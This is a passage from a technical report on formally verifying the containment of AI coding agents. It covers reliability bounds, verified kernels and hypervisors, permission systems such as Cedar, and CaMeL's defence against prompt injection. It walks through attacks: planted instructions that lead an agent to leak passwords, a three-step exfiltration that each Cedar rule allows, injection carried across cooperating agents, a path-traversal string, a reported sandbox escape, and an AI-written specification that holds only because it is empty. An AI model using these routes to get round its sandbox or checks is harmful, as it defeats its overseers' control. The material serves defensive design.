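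The bound applies to a single demand, but the coding agent's safety case covers three months, and a flaw in B persists from task to task. Suppose B is flawed, A fails on 1 task in 1,000, and B fails whenever A does. A leak is then about 95% likely over 3,000 tasks. The overall chance of at least one leak in that period can therefore be as high as 0.0095, which is nearly all of pB, even if the agent makes only honest mistakes.

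Zhao and colleagues point out that a system's chance of never failing is at least the probability that it is perfect, however long it runs. So for a long deployment, the measured rate for A adds little, and the case depends mainly on pB. To meet the coding agent's target of 1 in 10,000 over three months, the company would need a pB of about 1 in 10,000, which is at the optimistic end of the range that Littlewood and Rushby find credible.

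### Beliefs about A and B

The proof takes pA and pB as known numbers, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and these may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so become less sure of B as well. When beliefs are linked in this way, the average of the product pA × pB is larger than the product of the two averages.

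Littlewood and Rushby also use C to account for this. They assign a small probability, C, to the worst case, in which A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect, and treat the assessor's remaining beliefs about A and B as independent. But C is hard to estimate, and the final failure probability can never be lower than C.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, found bounds that hold however an assessor's beliefs about pA and pB are related. The simplest multiplies the claimed limits on pA and pB and adds the doubts about them. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that pB is below 1 in 100, they can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 10 million.

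The same beliefs also allow a much worse result, since they guarantee only that the expected failure probability is at most about 0.05. The two 5% doubts might come true together, and the assessor has not ruled out a system that then fails every time. This bound is close to the smaller of the two doubts, and tightening the claims hardly changes it. Ruling out the extremes lowers it much more. If the assessor is certain that pA is below 1 in 1,000 and pB is below 1 in 10, the bound drops to about 1 in 100,000. A safety case that reports only the 90% statement leaves out what might happen in the other 10%, which for a catastrophic harm is most of what a decision-maker needs to know.

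It is also unclear how an assessor should estimate pB. Testing B may not help, because a program with a very rare fault would pass the same tests as a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues report from their earlier work that, in the worst case, even an unlimited run of successful tests does not raise confidence that B is perfect.

They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some tiny number ε. A reactor with two expected demands a year for 50 years has about 100 in its lifetime, so an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives 99% confidence that none will fail. The bound becomes ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB, where pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. For some parameter values, this bound is tighter than the original and responds better to test results.

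The extra term raises the bound. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and the other numbers from the worked example, the bound is about 0.00011, nearly all of it from ε. The idea also seems poorly suited to a capable agent. A fault that turns up in 1 of 10,000 random demands is unlikely to affect a reactor that faces 100 demands in its lifetime, but an agent can search for the input that triggers it.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examined what happens when an assessor keeps the theorem's assumptions and updates on what each channel does in operation. If neither channel fails, the results are sensible. But if A fails once and B catches it, the probability that B is perfect rises to 1, because under step 2 an imperfect B would have failed too. If instead B fails once, that probability drops to 0, and the system's modelled reliability is no better than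 that of A alone. An assessor who records only whether the whole system failed would miss B's failure and become more confident.

This matters for AI agents because their logs could be full of such events. Every time a gateway blocks a forbidden message, A has failed and B has worked. An assessor who fed the first blocked message into this model would conclude that the gateway had no flaws, which one blocked message can't show. The product is a reasonable bound to calculate once, before deployment, but learning from operation requires a more realistic model of how an imperfect guard behaves.

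### How confident can a developer be?

All of these methods need an assessor who can give a meaningful numerical confidence, such as 99%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to assign such numbers to part of a cyber misuse safety case and found them hard to justify.

One worked example concerns the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on monitoring detecting the attack within a day, staff revising the safety case within five more days, and the model being offline a day after that. Counting the assumptions that link the evidence to the claims, this part of the safety case has seven components. Multiplying illustrative confidences of between 60% and 90% for each component gave an overall confidence of less than 20%. A more cautious method,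 which adds up the doubts about the components, gave zero. Either method requires about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future events. The fragment was also only a small part of a full case. They admit that their arithmetic is harsh, because it treats the components as independent and requires all of them to hold. A more thorough case, with more of its assumptions written down, therefore gets a lower score. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might do better, but leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence needed for catastrophic risks.

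A guard around an agent can provide that kind of support, because a leak needs both the agent and the guard to fail. But the 99% belief in the guard depends on a chain of the type they studied, which includes the specification, the hardware model, the proof checker and the assumption that every message passes through the gateway. If the chain has seven links, each needs about 99.86% for the whole to reach 99%. A proof checker with a long record might deserve that figure. The assumption about the gateway is harder to believe at that level, given the misconfigured environment that let Anthropic's models reach the internet. pB concerns whether such a flaw exists at all, and that environment had one even though the models reached the internet in only a tiny share of runs.

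## Verified sandboxes: what a proof of isolation covers

A gateway can control an agent's messages only if the agent has no other way to send them. A sandbox closes the other ways, usually with several layers:

- Process limits restrict what a running program may ask the operating system to do, for example which files it may open.
- The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces those limits and keeps programs out of one another's memory. Programs in separate containers, such as Docker's, still share one kernel.
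- A virtual machine has a kernel of its own. Beneath it, a program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer among several virtual machines.
- The processor enforces the memory boundaries that the kernel and hypervisor set. Some processors also offer confidential virtual machines, whose memory even the hypervisor can't read.

Process limits are only as reliable as the kernel that enforces them. For most agents that kernel is Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody has proved it correct as a whole. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 37 publicly listed vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years, five of them rated above 9 out of 10 for severity. It counts one for gVisor, a substitute kernel from Google that handles most of a program's requests before they reach Linux, though gVisor is younger and has fewer users.

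Researchers have had more success with smaller pieces. The best-known verified kernel is seL4. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. For hypervisors, Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* presents the first system mathematically proven to keep cloud virtual machines secure. For confidential virtual machines, Zhou (2024) introduced VeriSMo, a verified security module for AMD processors.

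Isolation is harder to prove for the processor. Zhou (2023) argues that years of optimisation have made it practically impossible to reason about isolation inside a single core, and cites Intel's position that side channels "can't be eliminated". A side channel reveals a secret through a by-product of computing with it, such as how long the computation takes. AI agents have since become much better at writing long proofs, but they would still need an accurate description of the chip, and manufacturers keep much of that information secret.

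### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel. It does only the most basic work, such as managing memory and passing messages, and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. This keeps it small enough to prove. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof of functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what the kernel's specification allows. Klein (2009) lists what they took for granted: the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches, and the hardware.

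Functional correctness rules out many ordinary bugs, but it doesn't by itself isolate programs, because a specification could allow one program to read another's memory. The developers therefore also proved integrity, which means that a program can change only what it has authority to change, and confidentiality, which means that it can learn only what it has authority to read.

Noninterference is the usual way to make "learn" precise. Suppose two computers differ only in a secret that an observer can't see. If both take the same step, the observer must still be unable to tell them apart. In symbols, *s* ∼ *t* implies step(*s*) ∼ step(*t*), where *s* ∼ *t* means that states *s* and *t* look the same to the observer. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives a simple example of a violation, in which a program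 checks a private value and, depending on the result, writes a 1 where the observer can see it. The program never copies the secret, but the observer can still infer something about it.

NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre behind seL4, announced a theorem of this kind for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. The security proofs apply only to some versions of the kernel. On 32-bit Arm processors, for example, they apply to the version without support for virtual machines. A company would probably need that support to run an agent's Linux software on seL4.

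seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiled program against the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. About 340 lines of Arm assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code remain outside the proof, and the developers have reviewed them by hand. They also worked out by hand the conditions under which virtual memory cannot disturb the kernel itself, and they ask users to trust that they found them all.

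Devices are a more practical obstacle. Most network cards and disks can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave well, so a company that connects one must also verify its driver. The 2013 theorem was stricter, requiring direct memory access to be off and devices to send no interrupts, conditions that an ordinary server doesn't meet.

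The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels. Programs that share a processor can affect each other's speed, and those variations can carry information even if neither program can read the other's memory. A slow channel may be enough to leak a secret key. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would get out in just over four minutes if something outside the sandbox were measuring the delays.

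*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work to close these channels. The kernel must either divide each shared part of the processor between programs, or reset it and wait for a fixed time before switching programs. The Intel-compatible and Arm processors that Sison's group tested lacked some of the instructions needed to do this. An experimental processor developed with ETH Zürich now has them, and the group is working on a proof that seL4 closes the channels on such hardware.

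Sison also found a gap between seL4's formal specification and the reference manual that programmers rely on. Nobody has proved that the specification has all the behaviour the manual describes. Proving this is hardest for calls that make one program wait for another, though proofs for a few such calls are almost complete. The gap would matter for a gateway running on seL4, because the gateway would spend much of its time waiting for messages from the agent. A proof of the gateway's code would have to assume that the kernel delivers those messages as the manual describes.

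### Three designs for AI agents

Most agents need Linux, so a company can't simply move them to seL4. Three designs from 2026 guarantee less than a full kernel proof but work with existing software. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) presents COBALT, which looks for arithmetic flaws in C and C++ code. ClawLess, by Lu and colleagues, checks an agent's permission settings. Both use Z3, a solver that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The design in *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware protection instead.

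| | COBALT | ClawLess | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | A particular calculation can't overflow | The settings obey general rules, and the agent obeys the settings | The agent's file and network operations follow the user's policy and appear in a log |
| Method | Z3 checks formulas based on the source code | Z3 checks the settings, and a monitor intercepts the agent's requests to the kernel | Two confidential virtual machines, one for the agent and one for the controls |
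| Trusted computing base | The translation into formulas, Z3, the compiler, the hardware | The translation of the settings, Z3, gVisor, Linux, the hardware | The processor, its firmware, all software in the control machine |
| Measured cost | About 87 nanoseconds a check for a prototype that runs alongside the program | None reported | 33% more time on local work, 7% more in total |
| Proved | The calculation, apart from its surrounding code | That the settings obey the rules | Nothing |
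| Enforced without proof | The prototype's limits | The settings | The whole policy |

Blain wrote in response to an incident in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos escaped from a sandbox during a test in which it was asked to try. Anthropic has not published the flaw involved. Blain argues that COBALT could have found the flaw beforehand if it was arithmetic, but he had no access to the sandbox's code.

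A typical check concerns a program that reserves memory for *n* items of 16 bytes each and stores the total size as a 32-bit number. A total above 2³² − 1, the largest 32-bit number, wraps round to a smaller one, so the program may reserve too little memory. With no limit on *n*, Z3 finds a value that causes this overflow. If the program first rejects any *n* above 2²⁸ − 1, the total is at most 2³² − 16, and Z3 proves that no allowed value causes an overflow. This proof covers every allowed *n*, but only for this one multiplication.

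Blain used COBALT to find flaws in NASA flight software, the Mosquitto message broker and the encryption library wolfSSL, whose developers merged a fix. None of these is an AI sandbox. COBALT's formulas omit the surrounding code, so it may flag a flaw that this code prevents. Blain has not measured the false-alarm rate on large programs, and he describes the method as less complete than seL4's.

His proof for the wolfSSL fix is also no evidence that the fix is right, though it may well be. He used Z3 to check whether a certain 32-bit value could exceed the largest 32-bit number. Z3 correctly found that it could not, but no 32-bit value in any program can. A safety case that cites a solver's result should include the exact query, so that a reviewer can spot a mistake like this.

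ClawLess makes the harsher assumption that the agent will eventually turn malicious and can attack any defence. Developers set permissions for each file, process and network connection at three levels: scripts the agent downloads, the agent itself, and the monitor that watches it. Z3 then checks these settings against general rules. For instance, a script may never have more permissions than the agent, and the agent may refer to a password without being able to read it.

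One rule permanently bars the agent from sending data over outbound connections once it has read a sensitive file. This would stop many leaks without having to recognise secrets in messages. But the coding agent needs secret files for its work, so it would lose its network access early in most tasks. If its model ran on a remote server, the agent could not continue unless the policy exempted the connection to that server, and secrets could then leak through that connection.

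Lu and colleagues describe ClawLess as enforcing "formally verified policies", but the verification covers only the permission settings. Software translates these permissions into rules about individual requests to the kernel, and small programs inside Linux check each request. Nobody has proved the translation or the checks correct. Lu and colleagues assume that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, while conceding that no software or hardware is free of them in practice. They also class the host's Linux kernel as something to protect, but the checks run inside that kernel, so a flaw there could disable them. They report no experiments, so the design's security and overhead are both uncertain.

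Airlock is meant to hold even if the agent takes over its whole virtual machine, including the kernel, and has help from the host computer. The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. Its file and network requests go to the control machine, which checks them against the user's policy and carries out the allowed ones. The control machine also keeps the real passwords and keys. The agent has only dummies, which the control machine replaces with the real ones in approved requests.

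An optional log preserves evidence if the controls fail. The control machine copies its records to an append-only ledger elsewhere, and no new encrypted web connection opens until the ledger contains a record of it. An attacker who later took over the control machine could add false records but not remove earlier ones.

The control machine runs a complete Linux kernel, so Airlock's trusted computing base is far bigger than seL4. But the agent can reach that kernel only through one device for messages and another for files, so it has much less to attack than if it shared the kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and the misuse of services that the policy allows, and they don't claim to close every timing channel.

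The test of Airlock's effect on speed covered 12 tasks, each run six times with Airlock and six times without. Time spent on local work rose from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task. Calls to the AI model take up most of a task's time, so the total rose only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and the log added another 4%. The 7% figure is rough, since the agent took a different number of steps each time, and disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock than without it.

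No processor on sale at the time had the Arm security features that Airlock needs, so the researchers measured its timings on a cheap development board that imitates those features in software. The security argument therefore depends on Arm's description of hardware that the researchers could not test.

### Verified isolation in a commercial cloud

In June 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its Nitro Isolation Engine generally available on servers with its Graviton5 processor. According to InfoQ (2026), these are the first machines in a major public cloud with formally verified hypervisor isolation.

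AWS made the proof manageable by changing the design. According to Amazon Science, the existing hypervisor also handled device drivers and business logic, and it had not been designed for verification. AWS moved the isolation logic into a small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, written in a restricted form of Rust. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but any operation that touches a customer's data must go through the engine, much as the coding agent must go through its gateway. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach.

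Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) report roughly 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs. The proofs show that the engine follows its specification, that other parties can't see a virtual machine's private data except through permitted flows, and that operations on one virtual machine don't change another's private data.

The proofs cover the main operations for managing virtual machines, but only part of the handling of memory faults and other aborts. They don't yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices, which include most network cards and GPUs. A safety case should use this later, narrower account rather than Mulligan's December 2025 announcement, which described the engine as correct for "all operations".

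Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs also assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, but until then outsiders have to rely on its description of the theorems. AWS addresses side channels with a design rule, described in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, that customers' virtual machines never share a core's fastest caches. The rule is a sensible precaution but is separate from the proof.

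AI agents run on Graviton processors. Meta agreed in April 2026 to deploy tens of millions of Graviton cores, according to Amazon's *The deal helps power the agentic workloads behind Meta’s AI efforts*, which lists code generation and multi-step tasks among the reasons for the demand. But the verified engine may not be what isolates Meta's agents. Amazon also says that its bare-metal machines let Meta run its own virtual machines, in which case Meta's software would separate one agent from another. Training large models still depends on GPUs, though a model in training could run its code in sandboxes on ordinary processors.

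The engine was also built for a different problem, which is keeping a cloud provider's customers apart. The company with the coding agent wants to keep its own agent from sending files out. If the company gives the agent's virtual machine an open network connection, the agent can send anything over it and the engine's theorems will still hold.

### The claim a proof could support

The coding agent's safety case depends on every message passing through the gateway. A verified kernel or hypervisor could support part of that as a separate subclaim:

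> Software running in the agent's virtual machine, whatever it is, can exchange data with anything outside that machine only through the machine's channel to the gateway. This claim does not cover timing channels.

The main evidence would be an isolation theorem about a named version of the hypervisor. The subclaim would also need these assumptions:

1. The configuration gives the agent's machine one channel, to the gateway, and satisfies the theorem's own conditions.
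2. The computer runs exactly the version that the theorem is about.
3. The agent's machine can trigger only operations that the proof covers.
4. No device can bypass the memory boundaries.
5. The processor and its firmware behave as the formal model describes.
6. Any code outside the proof, such as boot code, is correct.
7. The proof checker is correct, and so is the compiler unless a further proof covers the compiled program.

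Timing channels need a separate argument, such as giving the agent its own physical computer.

Some of these assumptions are easy to check. Attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report of the software that the computer loaded, would support the second assumption. Airlock uses attestation to let an outsider check the control machine's software and the restrictions on the agent's machine. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that such a report does not show whether the software has been compromised since it was loaded.

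The first assumption deserves the most scrutiny, because people change configurations far more often than processors. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied four popular programs for running agents and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities, and that safe use required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. The company could have a program compare the live settings with the theorem's conditions before every run and block the agent from starting if they differ.

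OpenAI's red-teaming found virtual-machine escapes. A verified hypervisor could prevent those caused by bugs in the code its proof covers. It would not have prevented the July escape through the package proxy, because the sandbox was supposed to let the model connect to the proxy. The subclaim could therefore have been true throughout, and the proxy would have needed its own proof or tests.

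## Verified permission systems for agent actions

A sandbox usually leaves the agent some channel to the outside, so the company also has to control how the agent uses its access. A permission system does this by checking each action, such as reading a file or calling a tool, against a policy. Like the gateway, it is a reference monitor, but it checks named actions and their arguments instead of network messages, so its rules can more closely match what the company cares about.

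### The PocketFlow proof

An agent framework is the software between a model and its tools. It sends the model a prompt, reads the reply and carries out the requested action. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) report what is, to their knowledge, the first machine-checked safety proof for an agent framework. The proof covers PocketFlow, a framework with only about 100 lines of code, and is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

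A developer using PocketFlow lays out the agent's work as a graph. Each node does one job, such as reading a document, and the action it emits determines which node runs next. The verified version has four kinds of action and a policy with three rules:

- The agent may read a file only if it is in the workspace folder.
- It may call a tool only if the tool is on an approved list.
- It may not exceed a fixed number of steps.

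These rules are "boundary-enforceable", meaning that software can check them without interpreting the model's output. Formally, the policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on a single step, where *s* and *s*′ are the framework's states before and after the step, *a* is the action the model chose, and *e* is the resulting event, such as a file read. If the framework blocks an action, the event is "no effect". A ban on sending data to unlisted addresses fits this form, but a ban on deceiving the user does not, because it depends on the meaning of the model's words.

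The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. The abstract model is a simple machine that captures what safe behaviour looks like. The concrete model follows PocketFlow's main loop in detail. The argument, which computer scientists call a refinement proof, has four parts:

1. Every step of the abstract model satisfies the policy, whatever actions arrive.
2. The two models start in corresponding states.
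3. Suppose the models are in corresponding states and the concrete one takes a step. The abstract one can then take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event, and the two end in corresponding states again.
4. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

For any sequence of actions, the two models start in corresponding states (part 2) and the abstract model can match each concrete step (part 3), so they correspond throughout. Each abstract step is safe (part 1), so the corresponding concrete step is also safe (part 4). For instance, if the agent asks for a file outside the workspace, the concrete loop refuses, the abstract model does nothing, and the two still correspond.

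The Dafny proof represents the AI model as a procedure with no body, constrained only to return an action of the right type. The proof must therefore hold for every sequence of such actions, including any that a highly capable attacker would choose. As a result, the theorem doesn't depend on how capable the model is. A red-team result does depend on capability, because a later model may succeed at attacks that the tested model failed to carry out.

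Moon and Varshney argue that the remaining condition, that the formal description matches the running software, also does not weaken as models improve. This is true of the match itself, but a stronger model is more likely to find any gap, so the chance of a failure in practice can still rise with capability.

### Specifications that are true by construction

A proof that a permission framework meets its specification doesn't show that the framework is safe if the specification places no limits on the agent. Suppose a framework reads any file the agent names, and an AI that has studied the code writes the specification "the framework reads the file that the agent names". The proof will succeed even though the framework is unsafe.

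Moon and Varshney used AI agents built on Claude models to write the specification, the models and the proof, so they had good reason to worry that an agent might weaken the safety property. They guard against this with an information barrier. The agent that writes the property sees a description of the framework's interface and a trusted template, but not the code. The property is then fixed, so the agents that see the code cannot weaken it.

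The barrier is expressed as zero mutual information between the property and the code, given the interface description, the template and the AI's weights. This condition is weaker than it seems, because PocketFlow has been public since 2024, so the weights may already contain its code, and the pipeline produces the interface description by exploring the code. The barrier still closes the most direct route for copying and adds little overhead.

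The pipeline also runs three checks before it accepts a specification. First, it checks that the Dafny code is well formed. Second, it removes the contents of the proof and confirms that Dafny rejects the result. Third, an AI inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, and Dafny must reject that too.

Moon and Varshney tested the pipeline with and without the barrier on two small agents. The barrier made little difference for the agent that reads files. The other agent retrieves documents from an approved list, but the template had no field for documents. With the barrier, the AI used the template's list of tool calls to represent documents and proved that every entry was on the approved list. Without the barrier, the AI left the list of tool calls empty because documents had no counterpart in the template. The theorem that every listed tool call is approved was then true because the list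 was empty, and no rule protected the documents.

The empty specification passed all three checks. Moon and Varshney conclude that the pipeline needs another check to confirm that each rule applies to something that can happen. Two agents are too few to estimate how often AI-written specifications fail like this, but a reviewer can easily guard against it by asking for a concrete forbidden action that each rule rejects. The version from behind the barrier also needs a human to confirm that "tool calls" in the theorem are the documents the agent reads.

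### Outside the modelled boundary

The theorem covers only effects that pass through the framework's typed actions. Moon and Varshney call the assumption that all effects do so "effect exclusivity". If the agent can run Python directly, or its process has an open network connection, it can bypass the framework, so operating-system isolation has to block those routes.

Dafny translates the verified loop into Python, so applying the proof to the running program also means trusting that translation, the Python runtime and the code that turns the model's reply into a typed action. Moon and Varshney tested the resulting program with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones.

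The exact wording of a rule matters even inside the boundary. The published theorem requires the path of every file the agent reads to start with the name of the workspace folder. If that test only compares characters, and nothing resolves the path first, then `/work/../secrets/key` passes because it starts with `/work`, even though the two dots lead back out of the folder.

The design also gives little protection once an approved tool can run arbitrary commands. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee then depends entirely on that tool. The coding agent has to run code to do its job, so a proof like this could cover which tools it calls, but not what its programs do.

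### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing authorisation rules, which determine who may do what to which resource. It allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could use Cedar to control agents' tool calls through a gateway that checks each request.

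As Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues explain in *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar's developers wrote a readable model of the language in about 1,700 lines of Lean and proved properties of that model, including that a matching `forbid` rule always takes precedence and that the order of the rules does not affect the result. They wrote the production code separately, in about 15,700 lines of Rust, and did not prove it correct.

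Cedar's developers also proved that rules accepted by its validator never cause a type error, such as comparing a name with a number. This matters for safety because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, so it might allow a request that a faulty `forbid` rule was meant to block.

The developers check the Rust code against the model by generating millions of random rules and requests each day and comparing the two programs' answers. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more. Some of these were in the model, which, for example, rejected a valid internet address.

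The random-input tests also missed bugs, including one in how the Rust code handled the `in` operator. Cedar uses `in` to decide whether a user belongs to a group or a file belongs to a folder, so a mistake there could change who gets access. The developers have since fixed the bug.

Millions of matching answers support a bound only for inputs from the same generator, and an attacker can choose inputs that the generator would almost never produce. In one generator's output, more than a third of the rules' conditions were just "true" or "false", which test very little. A safety case that uses Cedar should therefore treat the link between the proof and the production code as a test result. The developers tested the Rust code instead of verifying it directly because the tools for verifying Rust were too limited at the time. Now that AI agents can write very long proofs, a direct proof of the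 Rust code may be feasible.

A solver can also analyse Cedar's rules themselves. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a retailer whose agent may give discounts on orders of 50 items or more, except on limited-edition products. Someone then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The policy now allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, even though the longer rule looks stricter. Cedar's analysis covers every possible request and reports that the new policy is more permissive.

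A person still has to decide whether the change is what the retailer wants. This is especially important because AWS lets administrators describe a policy in ordinary English, which a language model then translates. The automatic checks catch a translation that allows everything or nothing, but they can miss a sensible rule that differs from the intended one.

### CaMeL: keeping instructions apart from data

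Rules about tool calls apply regardless of why the agent makes them, so an instruction hidden in a web page can lead an agent to make a harmful call that the rules allow. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is meant to prevent this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and it writes a Python program to do the task. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values such as a summary, but has no tools. Special software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security policies at each tool call.

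Suppose the user wants meeting notes summarized and the summary sent to Julie. If the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, the quarantined model might write a bad summary, but it cannot add a step that sends another email, because the program already exists. The security policies address attacks that this separation doesn't prevent. For example, if the program takes the recipient's address from the notes, an attacker could change the address, and a policy can block the message because the address came from an untrusted source.

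Other research groups have measured how much this protection reduces task completion, mostly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested CaMeL on 21 Slack tasks with each of four recent models. CaMeL completed 61 of 84 attempts with its policies off and 20 with them on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on the policies roughly halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed, to 18 of 48.

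CaMeL separates the two models even when the policies are off, so neither comparison includes the tasks lost to that separation. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss in teams of agents doing multi-step professional tasks. On average, the completion rate for teams of CaMeL agents was 21.6 percentage points lower than for unprotected teams. The gap was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so this loss may shrink as models get better at planning ahead, although better planning can't recover tasks that the policy forbids.

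*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, though that version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. But Zhou and colleagues found that their four models resisted every benchmark attack in the Slack tests even with the policies off, so these attacks may be too weak to show what the policies add.

CaMeL also has no proof that its tracking is complete, and Garby and colleagues found a leak that it misses. For example, a program can set a variable to "rich" and overwrite it only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the overwriting step never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret. The program can then email the word to anyone, which reveals that the balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues built an alternative in Lean, with a machine-checked noninterference theorem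 that covers every program in their language.

Another weakness appears when several CaMeL agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details through a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to Julie. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. The coordinator correctly treated this text as data, but pasted it into its request to the third agent. That agent's planner read the text as part of a trusted instruction, and the agent sent the email.

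All three agents had CaMeL's protection, so showing in a safety case that each agent is secure doesn't establish that the whole team is. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by passing data between agents through a separate channel that the planners cannot read. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channel.

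### Control through a type system

Zhou and colleagues enforce policies with a programming language's type system, which classifies values and operations and rejects programs that combine them wrongly. In their approach, called language-based agent control, the agent acts by writing small Haskell programs whose types also limit their effects. For example, a program of one type might be able to search a database of papers and save the entries it finds, but not write arbitrary text to a file. Haskell checks each program before it runs and rejects any that breaks these limits.

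Any property Haskell guarantees for all correctly typed programs provably still holds when those programs call an AI agent. The proof works by replacing each call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the type of its reply, and runs the reply only if it passes. The result is an ordinary Haskell program, so the guarantee applies to it. If the reply contains further calls to agents, the same replacement works for each, down to a fixed depth. The proof holds whatever the model writes, but it depends on Haskell's checker working and the types expressing the right policy.

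To test the approach against attacks stronger than the benchmark's, Zhou and colleagues forced their agents to obey planted instructions. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without an information-flow policy, depending on the model, and none succeeded with one. The policy also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use the language Scala in a similar way. Their library wraps a secret so that a program can compute with it only through functions that have no side effects. For instance, an agent can count the lines in a secret file, but the count also stays inside the wrapper, and the agent can't send the file or the count anywhere.

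### A rule for the coding agent

Suppose the company keeps its work in a folder called `project`, with subfolders `secrets` and `public`. The agent needs to read and write throughout the project, but may publish files only from `public`. In Cedar, two rules are enough:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"coder",
  action in [Action::"Read", Action::"Write"],
  resource in Folder::"project"
);

permit (
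  principal == Agent::"coder",
  action == Action::"Publish",
  resource in Folder::"public"
);
```

A planted comment in the code tells the agent to upload the password file. If the agent tries to publish the file directly, Cedar denies the request, because no rule permits it. But the agent can get the same passwords out in three steps:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish `secrets/passwords.txt` | Deny | The file is not in `public` |
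| Read `secrets/passwords.txt` | Allow | The file is in `project` |
| Write the passwords to `public/example.txt` | Allow | The file is in `project` |
| Publish `public/example.txt` | Allow | The file is in `public` |

Cedar applies the rules correctly each time, but the rules are about where a file is stored, and the harm comes from its contents. Odersky and colleagues warn that ordinary permission rules allow this kind of leak, in which an agent reads a secret in one step and sends it out in a later one.

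Cedar evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. The company could label each file that contains secret material and forbid the agent from publishing labelled files, but the software that keeps the labels up to date would then become part of the trusted computing base. A rule that depends on earlier actions, like the one in ClawLess, could stop the agent from publishing anything once it has read a secret. Tracking where data came from is more precise, since it would block publication of the copied passwords but still allow unrelated files. However, the tracking has to follow the data into the new file, and the label is lost if the agent copies the passwords with its own script, outside the tracked language.

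Some harmful actions involve no secret. Suppose an engineer tells the agent to fix a fault as described in a bug report and publish the result. An attacker has written the report, and the "fix" it describes weakens a login check. The agent reads the report, edits a public file and publishes it, all with permission and at the engineer's request. Garby and colleagues found the same problem in their agent, which resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

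*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds a check against the user's request. The agent must state its next action, the resources involved and the purpose, and a server compares this statement with its own records. In scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote, the server let through none of the 96 clear contradictions. The check could stop the agent from publishing a file when the engineer had asked only for a test run. But the weakened login check doesn't contradict the engineer's request, so a person or a monitor has to catch it by reading the code.

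## Formally specified monitoring rules: the Tether policy engine

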